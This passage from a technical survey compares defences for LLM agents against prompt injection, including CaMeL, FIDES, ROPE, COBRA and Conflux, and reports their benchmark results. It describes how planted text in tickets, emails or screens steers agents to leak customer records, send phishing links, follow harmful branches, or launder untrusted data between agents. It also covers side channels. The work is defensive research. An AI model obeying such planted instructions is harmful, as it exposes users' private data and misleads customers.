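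For common faults, the company could use Willison's exception for fixed categories. The quarantined model would choose from a list of known faults, and the program would send the company's prepared instructions for the chosen one. An attacker could then get the wrong instructions sent to the customer but couldn't add a link. The choice still depends on untrusted text, so the policy would need to permit it explicitly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of permission "endorsement". An employee would still have to approve replies about unfamiliar faults.

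### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

The second part concerns the arguments. *The LLMbda Calculus* states precisely, for its own model, that changing data labelled untrusted can't change any value that passes a test for being trusted. For example, if two runs differ only in what a stranger wrote in the ticket, a recipient that passes the test is the same in both. This is a form of noninterference, which a monitor can't enforce exactly by watching a single run. CaMeL instead tracks what each value depends on and refuses doubtful values, including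 some harmless ones.

Both parts depend on the user's request being honest and the labels being correct. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planner treats it as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes screening requests for suspicious links and phrases. That could catch careless mistakes, but adaptive attackers could exploit its weaknesses as they do those of other text filters.

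### Results on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, the agent solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under CaMeL and 84% without a defence. They describe these as results under attack. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Tallam and Miller give a lower figure of 67%, without naming a model. It appears to come from the first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, and the 77% from a later revision. Results for other models also vary widely:

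| Model | Condition | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Under attack | 77% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | No attack | 53.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | Under attack | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No attack | 51% | Not reported |

The GPT-4o rows come from *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which measured the undefended agent but used CaMeL's published figures because it couldn't fully reproduce them. The two columns may not be strictly comparable. Under attack, the agent with CaMeL did slightly better than the undefended one.

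The Haiku figure, 49 of 97 tasks, comes from tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, which also help explain the failures. They ran every task under both CaMeL and their own extension of it. In 22 tasks, the program failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. In another 17, both systems blocked the program for breaking a security policy, although there was no attack. A better planner should reduce the first kind of failure, but the second depends more on the policies and on how much the task relies on untrusted data.

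The security results come from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests left out designs like CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody has yet run a standardized, independent adaptive test across defences of this kind. An attacker who knows CaMeL's design would probably target the values the program uses, since planted text can't change the program.

The separation may also improve privacy. The planner never receives the contents of tickets or emails, so a company could use a cloud provider's model for planning and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

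### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

A program written in advance can't take a step that nobody foresaw, such as opening Bob's Drive document, which may help explain why CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. The program can also take data from the wrong source. Geambasu and colleagues show a CaMeL-style script for the Airbnb request that searches for mail from "Bob" without checking that it comes from the right Bob. A stranger who uses that name could supply the booking details without changing the program.

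Programs can include branches for cases that the planner foresees. For example, a user might ask the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add an event to the calendar. The user's request then lets the email's sender decide whether the event is added. CaMeL usually handles this by asking the user to approve the action, which has the same weaknesses as Progent's approvals.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested branching plans on an agent that operates a computer through clicks and typing, so its next step usually depends on what is on the screen. The planner writes one large program that repeatedly observes the screen, checks whether it matches an expected state, and then acts. These programs averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

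This worked better than one might expect. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the version using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to operate the screen completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first try and 62 (57%) within five tries. The 109 tasks appear to be those that the same model had completed without the defence, so the loss is still large. With the extra planning, the agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

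### Branch steering

Attackers can exploit the added branches. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In this kind of attack, called branch steering, the attacker uses false information to send the program down a harmful path it already contains. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both.

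Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, respond with COBRA, which limits what each branch may do. Before the agent reads the screen, the planner specifies the sites, tools and argument values that each branch may use. For example, a branch for dismissing a cookie notice could be barred from opening an unfamiliar site. Proxies check each web request and MCP call against the current branch's limits, since a click alone doesn't show what it will do.

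On the researchers' new benchmark of 101 tasks, branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a Dual LLM agent without such limits. It never succeeded against COBRA, which retained 97% of the Dual LLM agent's ability to do legitimate work. But the benchmark counts a harmful action as a successful attack only if it violates the limits in force, so this result is better evidence that COBRA enforces its limits than that the planner always sets them tightly enough. In these tests, the attacker also couldn't inspect the program and adapt to it.

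### Writing policies and checking the whole program

CaMeL's researchers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain its policies. Even the four environments in the AgentDojo benchmark needed 28 policies for tools that change something and rules for labelling the output of 46 other tools, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. A company with hundreds of internal tools would have far more to write, and each mistake could block work or let an attack through.

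Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or outward-facing actions would need full checks and strong approval. They expect this to preserve most legitimate work, but the figure they cite comes from other access control systems, and they didn't test the idea on CaMeL. It would do little for the support desk, because sending email falls in the strictest group.

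A CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, though it can use the history of each argument. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about the whole program and checks them before the program runs. It turns the program into a diagram of its possible steps and branches, then uses a model checker to search every path for violations. If the checker finds a violation, the planner receives the path that contains it and can try to repair the program.

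A support desk could require every ticket that the agent reads to lead to a reply or a referral to staff:

AG(read_ticket ⇒ AF(send_email ∨ refer_to_staff))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". By Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it cannot enforce a condition that something must eventually happen. CaMeLoT can check such a condition because the complete program exists before it runs. The check establishes that every path through the program includes the required call, but the call could still fail when the program runs.

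In a test based on a security team's work, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test illustrates what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often that would matter. In four further tests, the user's request led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write unsafe programs, for instance by telling it to skip an approval, and CaMeLoT caught those too. CaMeL's defences against planted text don't address programs made unsafe by the user's own request.

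CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL's runtime checks. It fully covered 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies, and the other six depended on facts that aren't available in advance, such as who can read a shared file. When it can't determine a value's source, it treats the value as untrusted, which can block safe programs.

### Side channels and misleading text

Private data can also leak without appearing in any argument. Suppose a program fetches a page from an outside website once for each unpaid invoice. Every request looks the same, but the website's owner can count them to learn how many invoices are unpaid. Errors can leak data too. If a program stops whenever a private value meets some condition, an outsider waiting for its next request can learn something about that value when the request doesn't arrive.

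Tallam and Miller write that CaMeL omits such side channels, but Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's researchers built two working ones. One used an indirect dependency, and the other used an error that the attacker triggered. The researchers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". The attacker's options are limited, because a revealing loop has to come from the user's task and can't be added to the program by planted text.

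Tallam and Miller propose that the interpreter block actions with outside effects, or ask for confirmation, when the length of a loop depends on private data. They also suggest combining repeated requests into one and handling errors as ordinary results, so that the program continues the same way whether or not an error occurs. They report no tests of how well these measures work. Narisetty and colleagues warn that thorough tracking of indirect influences makes it harder to keep the monitor small enough to verify.

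CaMeL doesn't try to prevent misleading text that triggers no harmful tool call. A poisoned document can still produce a false summary, and an employee may act on it. Tallam and Miller propose having a model check the agent's output for suspicious links and instructions, which again relies on a filter. Willison's 2023 proposal includes a firmer rule that allows links and images only to approved addresses. That could stop a leak like EchoLeak if the approved addresses have no gaps, but it wouldn't prevent false summaries.

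### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asks one agent to query a database and another to send messages. All three ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but an attacker had planted instructions in the database.

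The coordinator's planner never read those instructions, but its program inserted the summary into a request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's planner then wrote a program that sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. They had switched off CaMeL's argument policies, but a rule requiring a trusted recipient might not have helped, since the outsider's address was now part of the program.

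The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's tags. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL by itself and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's standard attacks thus rarely exploited the gap, so the attack built to exploit it is better evidence that the gap matters. Multi-CaMeL reduced useful work, but only modestly for the strongest models.

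### Why a proxy can't add CaMeL to an existing agent

Narisetty and colleagues list CaMeL as a design that requires rewriting the agent. When an ordinary agent calls send_email, the model has already read the ticket, and the gateway receives the recipient's address as plain text with no record of how the model arrived at it. CaMeL's interpreter has that record because it ran the program that produced the address.

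A proxy on model traffic could try to hide the ticket from the agent's model by replacing its text with a name such as $VAR1. But the agent would still need a way to use the hidden text, so the proxy would have to provide a quarantined model, put the real values into later tool calls and track their sources. It would also have to stop the agent's model from changing its plan in response to untrusted data. A proxy that did all this would control the agent's planning loop and would therefore be a new runtime.

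COBRA uses proxies in much the same places as a commercial gateway does. They work because COBRA replaces the agent's planner with one that writes the program and its limits before reading anything untrusted. Without that planner, the same proxies could enforce only rules from another source, such as a fixed list of permitted sites. A gateway vendor could supply the enforcement for a system like CaMeL, but the company running the agent would still need to rebuild it around a new planner.

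That may be worthwhile for a job with predictable steps, such as answering support tickets about known faults. CaMeL is a much poorer fit for a coding agent, which runs a test, reads the error and decides what to change next. Most of the agent's useful decisions depend on text that CaMeL's planner never reads.

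## FIDES and ROPE: trust labels that follow the data

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planner choose each step as it goes and read untrusted text when it has to. Microsoft researchers designed FIDES so that the planner loses some permissions after reading such text. ROPE, published in August 2026, lets the agent read everything and checks where the important values in its tool calls came from. Both designs need a reliable record of who supplied each piece of data.

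### How labels combine

FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. It labels each piece of data, passes the labels on to whatever it computes from that data, and checks them before the data reaches a tool that could do harm.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), like a two-level version of Biba's scheme. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the system computes z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

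- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

On the support desk, the customers Ana and Ben may each read only their own record, while staff may read both. Text that draws on both records may therefore go only to staff.

Before each consequential tool call, FIDES can apply two policies. The trusted action policy allows the call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it or the arguments that the policy protects. The permitted flow policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

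Under permitted flow, a planted instruction can still make the agent send an email, but the policy limits what the email can reveal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool call to send data out if the call satisfies either policy. A user can then deliberately send a private file to an outsider, as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

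### Over-tainting

The simplest way to label a model's output is to treat it as a product of the whole context, as Maloyan and Namiot's gate does. This causes over-tainting, where one untrusted read makes every later call untrusted, including calls that had nothing to do with that text.

Costa and colleagues tested how adding labels and policy checks to an otherwise ordinary GPT-4o agent affected its task completion on AgentDojo. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

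| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole context, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent lost more than half of its completed tasks in Banking and Slack. It lost none in Travel, where the policies let many tools run after the agent reads untrusted data, as long as no private data leaks.

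### Variables and the separate model

FIDES reduces over-tainting by keeping most untrusted text out of the planner's context. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. It gives the planner any field that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive, stores the other fields in variables, and gives the planner only the variables' names. The planner might therefore read an email's date but not its body.

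The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It also has two tools for using the contents:

- query_llm sends the variable to a separate model without tools, like CaMeL's quarantined model, and stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can require a particular form of answer, such as yes or no.
- inspect shows the contents to the planner, and the context takes on their label.

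### Variant A, step by step

In variant A, planted text in Ana's ticket asks the agent to send customer records to an outsider. Assume again that the company's own software assigns the customer number. Under FIDES, a normal run would carry these labels:

| Step | What the planner receives | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | The full text | T | Anyone |
| read_ticket returns the customer number | The number | T | Staff, Ana |
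| read_ticket returns the messages | The name #messages | U | Staff, Ana |
| read_customer returns Ana's record | The record | T | Staff, Ana |
| query_llm writes a fix from #messages | The name #reply | U | Staff, Ana |
| send_email to Ana's address, with #reply as the body | The result of the check: allowed | The call and recipient are T, the body is U | Ana may read the body |

As in CaMeL, the planted text reaches only the separate model. The planner's context remains trusted throughout, so it can still send the reply.

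Now suppose the planner has to inspect #messages to choose its next step. Doing so makes its context untrusted, and the planted text may lead it to read Ben's record. If it does, the context's permitted readers shrink to {staff, Ana} ∩ {staff, Ben} = {staff}, and an email to the outsider fails both policies.

FIDES also blocks an email to Ana, so it stops the attack when Ana is the attacker. Like the FORGE rule for the support desk, it would block even an honest reply if the agent had opened Ben's record.

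In variant B, the harmful link travels in #reply, and both policies allow the email. Requiring the email body to be trusted would be as impractical here as under CaMeL. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy let an agent with an untrusted context send Slack messages if they contained no web address and leaked no private data. A support desk could use the same rule if it never needs to send customers a link.

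### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

With GPT-4o and AgentDojo's standard attack, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so the variables mainly help by letting the agent do more work under the same checks.

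AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers excluded them after reading the runs, because the benchmark sometimes counts a blocked call or a message that the policy permits as a success. The reported zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but it doesn't count harmful messages that the policy allows.

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% without them. The researchers describe the loss of utility as modest, which is hard to accept given these results. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

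Some tasks failed by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but once the agent has read the file, the system blocks most of the actions those instructions call for. Such content determines the next step in about 43% of Banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of Workspace tasks.

FIDES also doesn't protect against what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only private data that flows directly into a call. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would cover both direct flows and such inferences, but concluded that it would essentially forbid any public write after a private read.

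### Counting approvals instead of failures

In these results, a task counts as failed when FIDES blocks a necessary action. Many products would ask the user instead. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for instance, asks before every tool call that isn't read-only. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the benefit of labels is fewer such questions, because the agent has to ask only about calls that break the policy.

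They measure this in two ways. Let v(i) be the number of calls in task i that break the policy, and n the number of tasks:

- The approval load is the sum of v(i) over all completed tasks.
- The completion rate at k is the number of completed tasks with v(i) ≤ k, divided by n.

The team also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies. Before revealing a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user does, they are relabeled as trusted.

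The results below are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. PRUDENTIA's approval load follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, PRUDENTIA stopped all attacks without asking for any approvals. That test was easy because the user only wanted the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading anything untrusted.

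The approval counts come from runs without attacks, and the team assumed that users would approve every call in a successful run. For the security results, the team assumed users would reject every malicious call. The tests therefore measure how often the agent has to ask for approval, but don't test whether people can tell which calls to approve.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft ships FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a post from 20 May, says that versions 1.3.0 and later include FIDES. In June, Microsoft's documentation described it as available only for Python, with a .NET version to follow. FIDES runs inside the agent's runtime, around each tool call. Developers have to add it to their own agents and label their data sources, so a company can't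 get the same protection by routing traffic through a gateway.

Microsoft's pages conflict on how FIDES labels a tool's output when the developer forgets to. The May post says that FIDES treats the output as trusted and public. The documentation says in one passage that the default is untrusted and public, and in another that a tool without a label passes on the combined label of its inputs. A developer would have to test the installed version or label every source.

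The May default is the most dangerous, because it would treat an attacker's text from an unlabelled tool as trusted. The untrusted default protects integrity better but does nothing more for confidentiality. If a developer forgot to label read_customer, FIDES would treat customer records as public, and the confidentiality check would allow them to be sent to anyone. Narisetty and colleagues consider the initial labelling of data the foundation of all such designs, and they found it poorly specified in every system they surveyed.

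The documented labels are also simpler than those in the research. Data is public, private or user_identity (the most sensitive level), and each tool accepts data up to a maximum level. These levels can't distinguish Ana's record from Ben's. If send_email accepts private data, Ben's record can go to Ana. If it accepts only public data, the agent can't email Ana once her own record is in its context.

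Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A planted instruction tells it to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES blocks the comment because the file has made the context private. But the comment tool in the example has only a confidentiality limit, so an agent that had read only the public bug report could apparently still post a harmful link, the equivalent of variant B.

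By default, the product hides untrusted tool results in variables, as in the research. If a developer turns this off, one bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted. Microsoft acknowledges this can be too strict and is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when the agent compresses old text.

### How ROPE decides which origins to accept

ROPE doesn't label the agent's context, so reading a hostile ticket doesn't restrict what the agent may do next. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, instead label the texts that the agent reads and compare the values in its tool calls with them. Read-only calls always pass. For other calls, ROPE works in four steps:

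1. Before deployment, developers list the sensitive parameters of each tool, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each a default rule.
2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router can replace a default with a rule that suits the task. It receives the request, the list and trusted facts about the user's account, but no tool results.
3. As the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of each text from the platform's own data, such as the verified sender of an email. It ignores what the text says about its author.
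4. Before a call that changes something or sends data out, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value satisfies its rule.

The main rules are:

| Rule | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Request | Values in the user's request or account identity |
| Named source | The same, plus values in content from an authenticated source that the user named |
| Records | Values in the request, or in protected fields of the user's own records |
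| Fixed | Only values that the router took from the request |
| Free | Any value |

For an irreversible action such as deleting a repository, the default rule accepts no value, and the router has to set the target from the request. A call passes only if the rule for each sensitive parameter currently accepts that parameter's value. The rules stay the same during a task, but they can accept more values as the agent reads more trusted text.

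A value has to match in full. If a trusted text contains ana@client.example, the shorter address a@client.example doesn't pass. If the platform can't trace a web page or file to an authenticated author, all of its content counts as untrusted, even if the user named the page or file.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value that appears only in attacker-writable text can't pass a rule based on the request, a named source or the user's records, as long as the platform's records are accurate and the list of parameters is complete. Rewording an injection also can't change the decision about a given value. But the check can't establish that the agent took the value from the accepted text, and AgentCore's comparison with an earlier lookup has the same limit. An injection can still make the agent choose the wrong one of the accepted values.

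In variant A, ROPE would block the outsider's address if the rule for recipients accepts only addresses from the customer database. If Ana were the attacker, ROPE would do worse than FIDES, because her address is valid, looking up Ben's record is a read-only call, and ROPE has no labels for who may read the email's contents.

### ROPE's results

ROPE did much better than the earlier designs on AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks. An undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, it completed 18.3% and 3.2% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, it completed 6.7%. Across four models, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded with ROPE.

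Ma and colleagues also compared ROPE with PFI, which hides untrusted text from the planner. In one task, the user wanted to send SSH keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the planner made one up and sent the keys there. ROPE let the agent read the address and then checked it. Hiding text from a planner can therefore cause mistakes even without an attacker.

AutoDojo's adaptive attack revises each injection over only six rounds. It hardly affected ROPE but raised the success rate of attacks against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on the model Qwen3-235B. Another attack, which spreads its goal over several steps, never succeeded against ROPE on the three models tested. Several of ROPE's developers also worked on AgentDyn and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be more convincing.

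The results also depend on a strong router. The team used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the rules, even when the much weaker GPT-4o-mini ran the agent:

| Router | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Three cheaper models | 20.0% to 23.3% | 1.6% to 5.8% |
| The same three, allowed only to tighten the default rules | 15.0% to 18.3% | 0% |
| No router, default rules only | 25.0% | 0% |

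With a cheap router, a company would do better to use the default rules alone.

### The 51 attacks that still succeeded

Ma and colleagues examined every static attack that succeeded against ROPE on AgentDyn and on AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel environments.

| Where the harm occurred | Cases |
|---|---|
| In the agent's message to the user | 23 |
| In content sent to a legitimate recipient | 21 |
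| In a sensitive choice that the user had left to attacker-writable content | 7 |
| Total | 51 |

Only the last seven cases came from AgentDyn. The other 44 came from AgentDojo's Slack and Travel environments, so the low rates on AgentDyn don't reflect them.

In the 23 message cases, the agent recommended a hotel that the planted text promoted, so there was no harmful tool call to block. A company could filter the agent's answers, but a false recommendation can look exactly like an honest one.

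The 21 content cases are variant B. In 19 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to send someone a phishing link on Slack. In one run, the user asked the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The article contained planted text, and the agent sent Alice the link before it sent the summary. ROPE accepted the recipient because the user had named her, and it had no origin rule for the message's text. Ana's address would pass the same way on the support desk.

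A stricter rule could treat links in a message as sensitive values and accept them only from the request or the company's own help pages. That would suit a support desk that sends standard links, but not an agent that has to share links from the articles it reads. The rule wouldn't stop harmful advice that contains no links. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms certify content as well as identity, which could help with known documents but not with newly written text.

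The seven remaining attacks succeeded because the user had let an untrusted text supply a sensitive value. The legitimate value and the attacker's value had the same origin, so a check on origin couldn't separate them.

### When untrusted content has to drive the action

ROPE usually blocks such values, which is safer but leaves legitimate tasks unfinished. Of 411 task runs without attacks, 215 failed. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of the failures, and in 83 of those 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. In one, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The payee's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment.

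Costa and colleagues discuss a similar task, in which the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can handle it as follows:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their text in a variable.
2. The separate model answers whether there is a meeting request, with only yes or no allowed.
3. The planner inspects the answer.
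4. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The yes or no comes from untrusted text, so the strict trusted action policy would block the event. FIDES can add the answer's type to its label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information, while rejecting untrusted free text. An attacker can still create an event and choose its details, but can't add other actions to the plan.

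The exception becomes weaker when the planner asks many questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry ten bits, or 1,024 combinations, but the rule for combining labels still counts the result as a single yes or no. The AgentDojo tests didn't use these restricted answers, so FIDES's results don't show how well they work.

ROPE can allow more if the user names a source. If the request is to add meetings from Alice's emails, the event's details can come from any email that the platform has verified as hers. This would stop a stranger who uses Alice's name, but not someone who has taken over her account. A detail could also pass if Alice had quoted it from a stranger's message. The electricity bill has no such solution unless the company's payment details are already in a protected record.

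### Approval and approval fatigue

When labels aren't enough to determine whether a call is safe, systems usually ask the user. People who see many requests can start approving them without reading them carefully, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues see the same danger in asking users to endorse actions based on untrusted content. Asking less often should help, but the remaining requests must still give the user enough information to decide.

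In FIDES, Microsoft's approval request names the tool and the label that caused the block. After the agent has read a public bug report, the request would show the same tool name and label for a harmless file change as for a malicious one. The user needs to know what the change is and which part came from the report. Microsoft acknowledges that its approvals are coarse and says it wants to explain the reasons better.

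Endorsing data can replace many approvals with one. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again.

But if an attacker has planted an eleventh instruction in the email, the endorsement covers that too. With separate approvals, the user would have another chance to notice the unwanted call, though by then they may be approving without reading. Endorsement therefore makes sense for a short email that the user can read in full, but approving individual actions is safer for a long document or a web page.

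For the electricity bill, the agent could ask the user only about the account number, show that it came from the bill, and leave the rest of the payment to the usual checks. If the user confirms the number with the electricity company, the system could save it as a protected record. Later payments to that account would pass without another request, but the agent would ask again if a future bill had a new account number.

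## Conflux: a formal rule for whose authority counts

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, but how far a person can be trusted depends on the action. A colleague may have permission to update customer records but not to pay invoices. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford published a design called Conflux as a preprint in November 2026. It records who wrote the information behind an action and checks whether each of those people may perform it. Conflux attempts to define precisely the trust boundary that Copilot lacked in EchoLeak, where an outsider's email determined what happened to internal data.

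### The rule

Conflux uses three terms in a precise sense:

- A principal is a user or another agent that can write information. Documents and databases aren't principals, but whoever wrote their contents is.
- A principal influences an action if that principal's information contributed to it. The information may have supplied a value in the call, or affected the choice of tool, recipient or next step.
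- An action escalates privilege if at least one principal who influenced it lacks permission for it when it runs.

A program outside the model, called ITES, makes the decision. Let I(a) be the recorded set of principals who influenced action a, and let P(u, a) mean that principal u currently has permission for a. ITES permits a only if I(a) is known, I(a) isn't empty, and

P(u, a) holds for every u ∈ I(a)

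If any input has no recorded author, ITES treats the whole set as unknown and refuses the action. ITES looks up permissions in the organization's existing access control system.

Each additional principal can remove permissions but never add any. This makes the rule a version of Biba's that keeps a list of names instead of a single trust level. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no safe rule with the same list and the same permissions can allow more than theirs.

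### Ava's request and Ben's report

In the preprint's main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the repair status from a report that Ben wrote. Ben's report supplies the value that the agent will write, so I(a) = {Ava, Ben}, even though Ben didn't ask for anything. ITES allows the update if both of them may update customer records, but refuses it if only Ava may, even if the report is accurate and contains no instructions.

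Ben's report may also affect the agent's choice of tool, which CaMeL would prevent. If something in the report leads the agent to email the record to a supplier, ITES checks whether Ava and Ben are both allowed to send it there. It works without a plan written in advance and without deciding whether the report contains an attack.

The rule doesn't protect against people who misuse permissions they already have. If Ben is allowed to update customer records, he can put a false status in his report and the agent will copy it. ITES allows this because Ben could have made the same change himself.

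### Variant A on the support desk

In variant A, Ana opens a ticket, and a stranger adds a message asking the agent to send customer records to an outsider. An employee then asks the agent to answer the ticket. Once the agent has read the thread, the employee, Ana and the stranger all influence its next action. The stranger has no permission to send email from the support desk, so ITES refuses to send the records, however the stranger worded the request.

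ITES would also refuse the honest reply to Ana, because the agent has still read the stranger's message. It would probably refuse even without that message, because Ana is unlikely to have permission to send email from the company's system. The company would have to add a rule that customers may influence emails to their own recorded address. Conflux checks such limits on arguments separately, by comparing each principal's permissions with each argument that the developer has marked as sensitive.

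| Who wrote in the thread | People behind the reply to Ana | Decision with the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Employee, Ana | Allowed |
| Ana and a stranger with planted text | Employee, Ana, stranger | Refused |
| Ana and a stranger with a harmless comment | Employee, Ana, stranger | Refused |
| Ana and someone whose identity the desk can't verify | Unknown | Refused |

The second row also covers variant B, because ITES blocks the email with the harmful link based on who wrote in the thread. But this lets anyone who can write to a ticket stop the agent from answering it.

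If Ana is the attacker and wants Ben's record sent to her own address, the added rule permits the email. Stopping it would require Conflux's separate check on who may see the data. The preprint's formal guarantee doesn't cover that case. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat messages as disclosures, which their theorem covers only if the organization defines a permission for sending them. They state that the theorem isn't a result about data theft.

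### Why the text alone can't settle the question

ITES needs the name of each text's author because no filter can guarantee to catch an attack from the text alone, as the preprint proves in its first proposition. If a support manager and an attacker each write the same note asking for a $400 refund, a deterministic control that receives only the employee's request and the note must allow both refunds or refuse both.

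A more capable classifier doesn't help, because there is no difference between the two sessions for it to find. Reading the model's internal values doesn't help either, since the same input produces the same values. A filter that decides at random would be equally likely to allow the refund in both sessions.

Taken literally, the proposition has an exception, because a filter that refuses everything never admits an unauthorized action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt discuss this case and point out that such a defence completes no tasks. The proof rules out a filter that blocks every unauthorized action and still allows the authorized ones.

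A vendor whose product only scans text therefore can't honestly promise both. The proof doesn't cover a product that also receives the sender's verified identity with each text, so buyers should ask whether theirs receives it and uses it in its decisions.

The proof does not establish how often scanners make mistakes in practice. In a given company, a manager and an attacker may rarely write identical texts, and only measurements such as the adaptive tests can determine the actual error rate.

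### Why permissions alone can't choose the action

The second proposition concerns the opposite limit. Suppose two customers report a broken device, and one wants a refund while the other wants a replacement. In both cases, the same people have permission to arrange either one. A rule that uses only names and permissions can't tell the two cases apart, so it must either refuse both actions or choose without knowing what the customer wants.

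In Conflux, the model interprets the request and proposes an action, which ITES can only allow or refuse. A model that misreads a ticket can therefore still send a replacement to a customer who wanted a refund, as long as everyone involved had permission for the replacement.

### The confinement theorem

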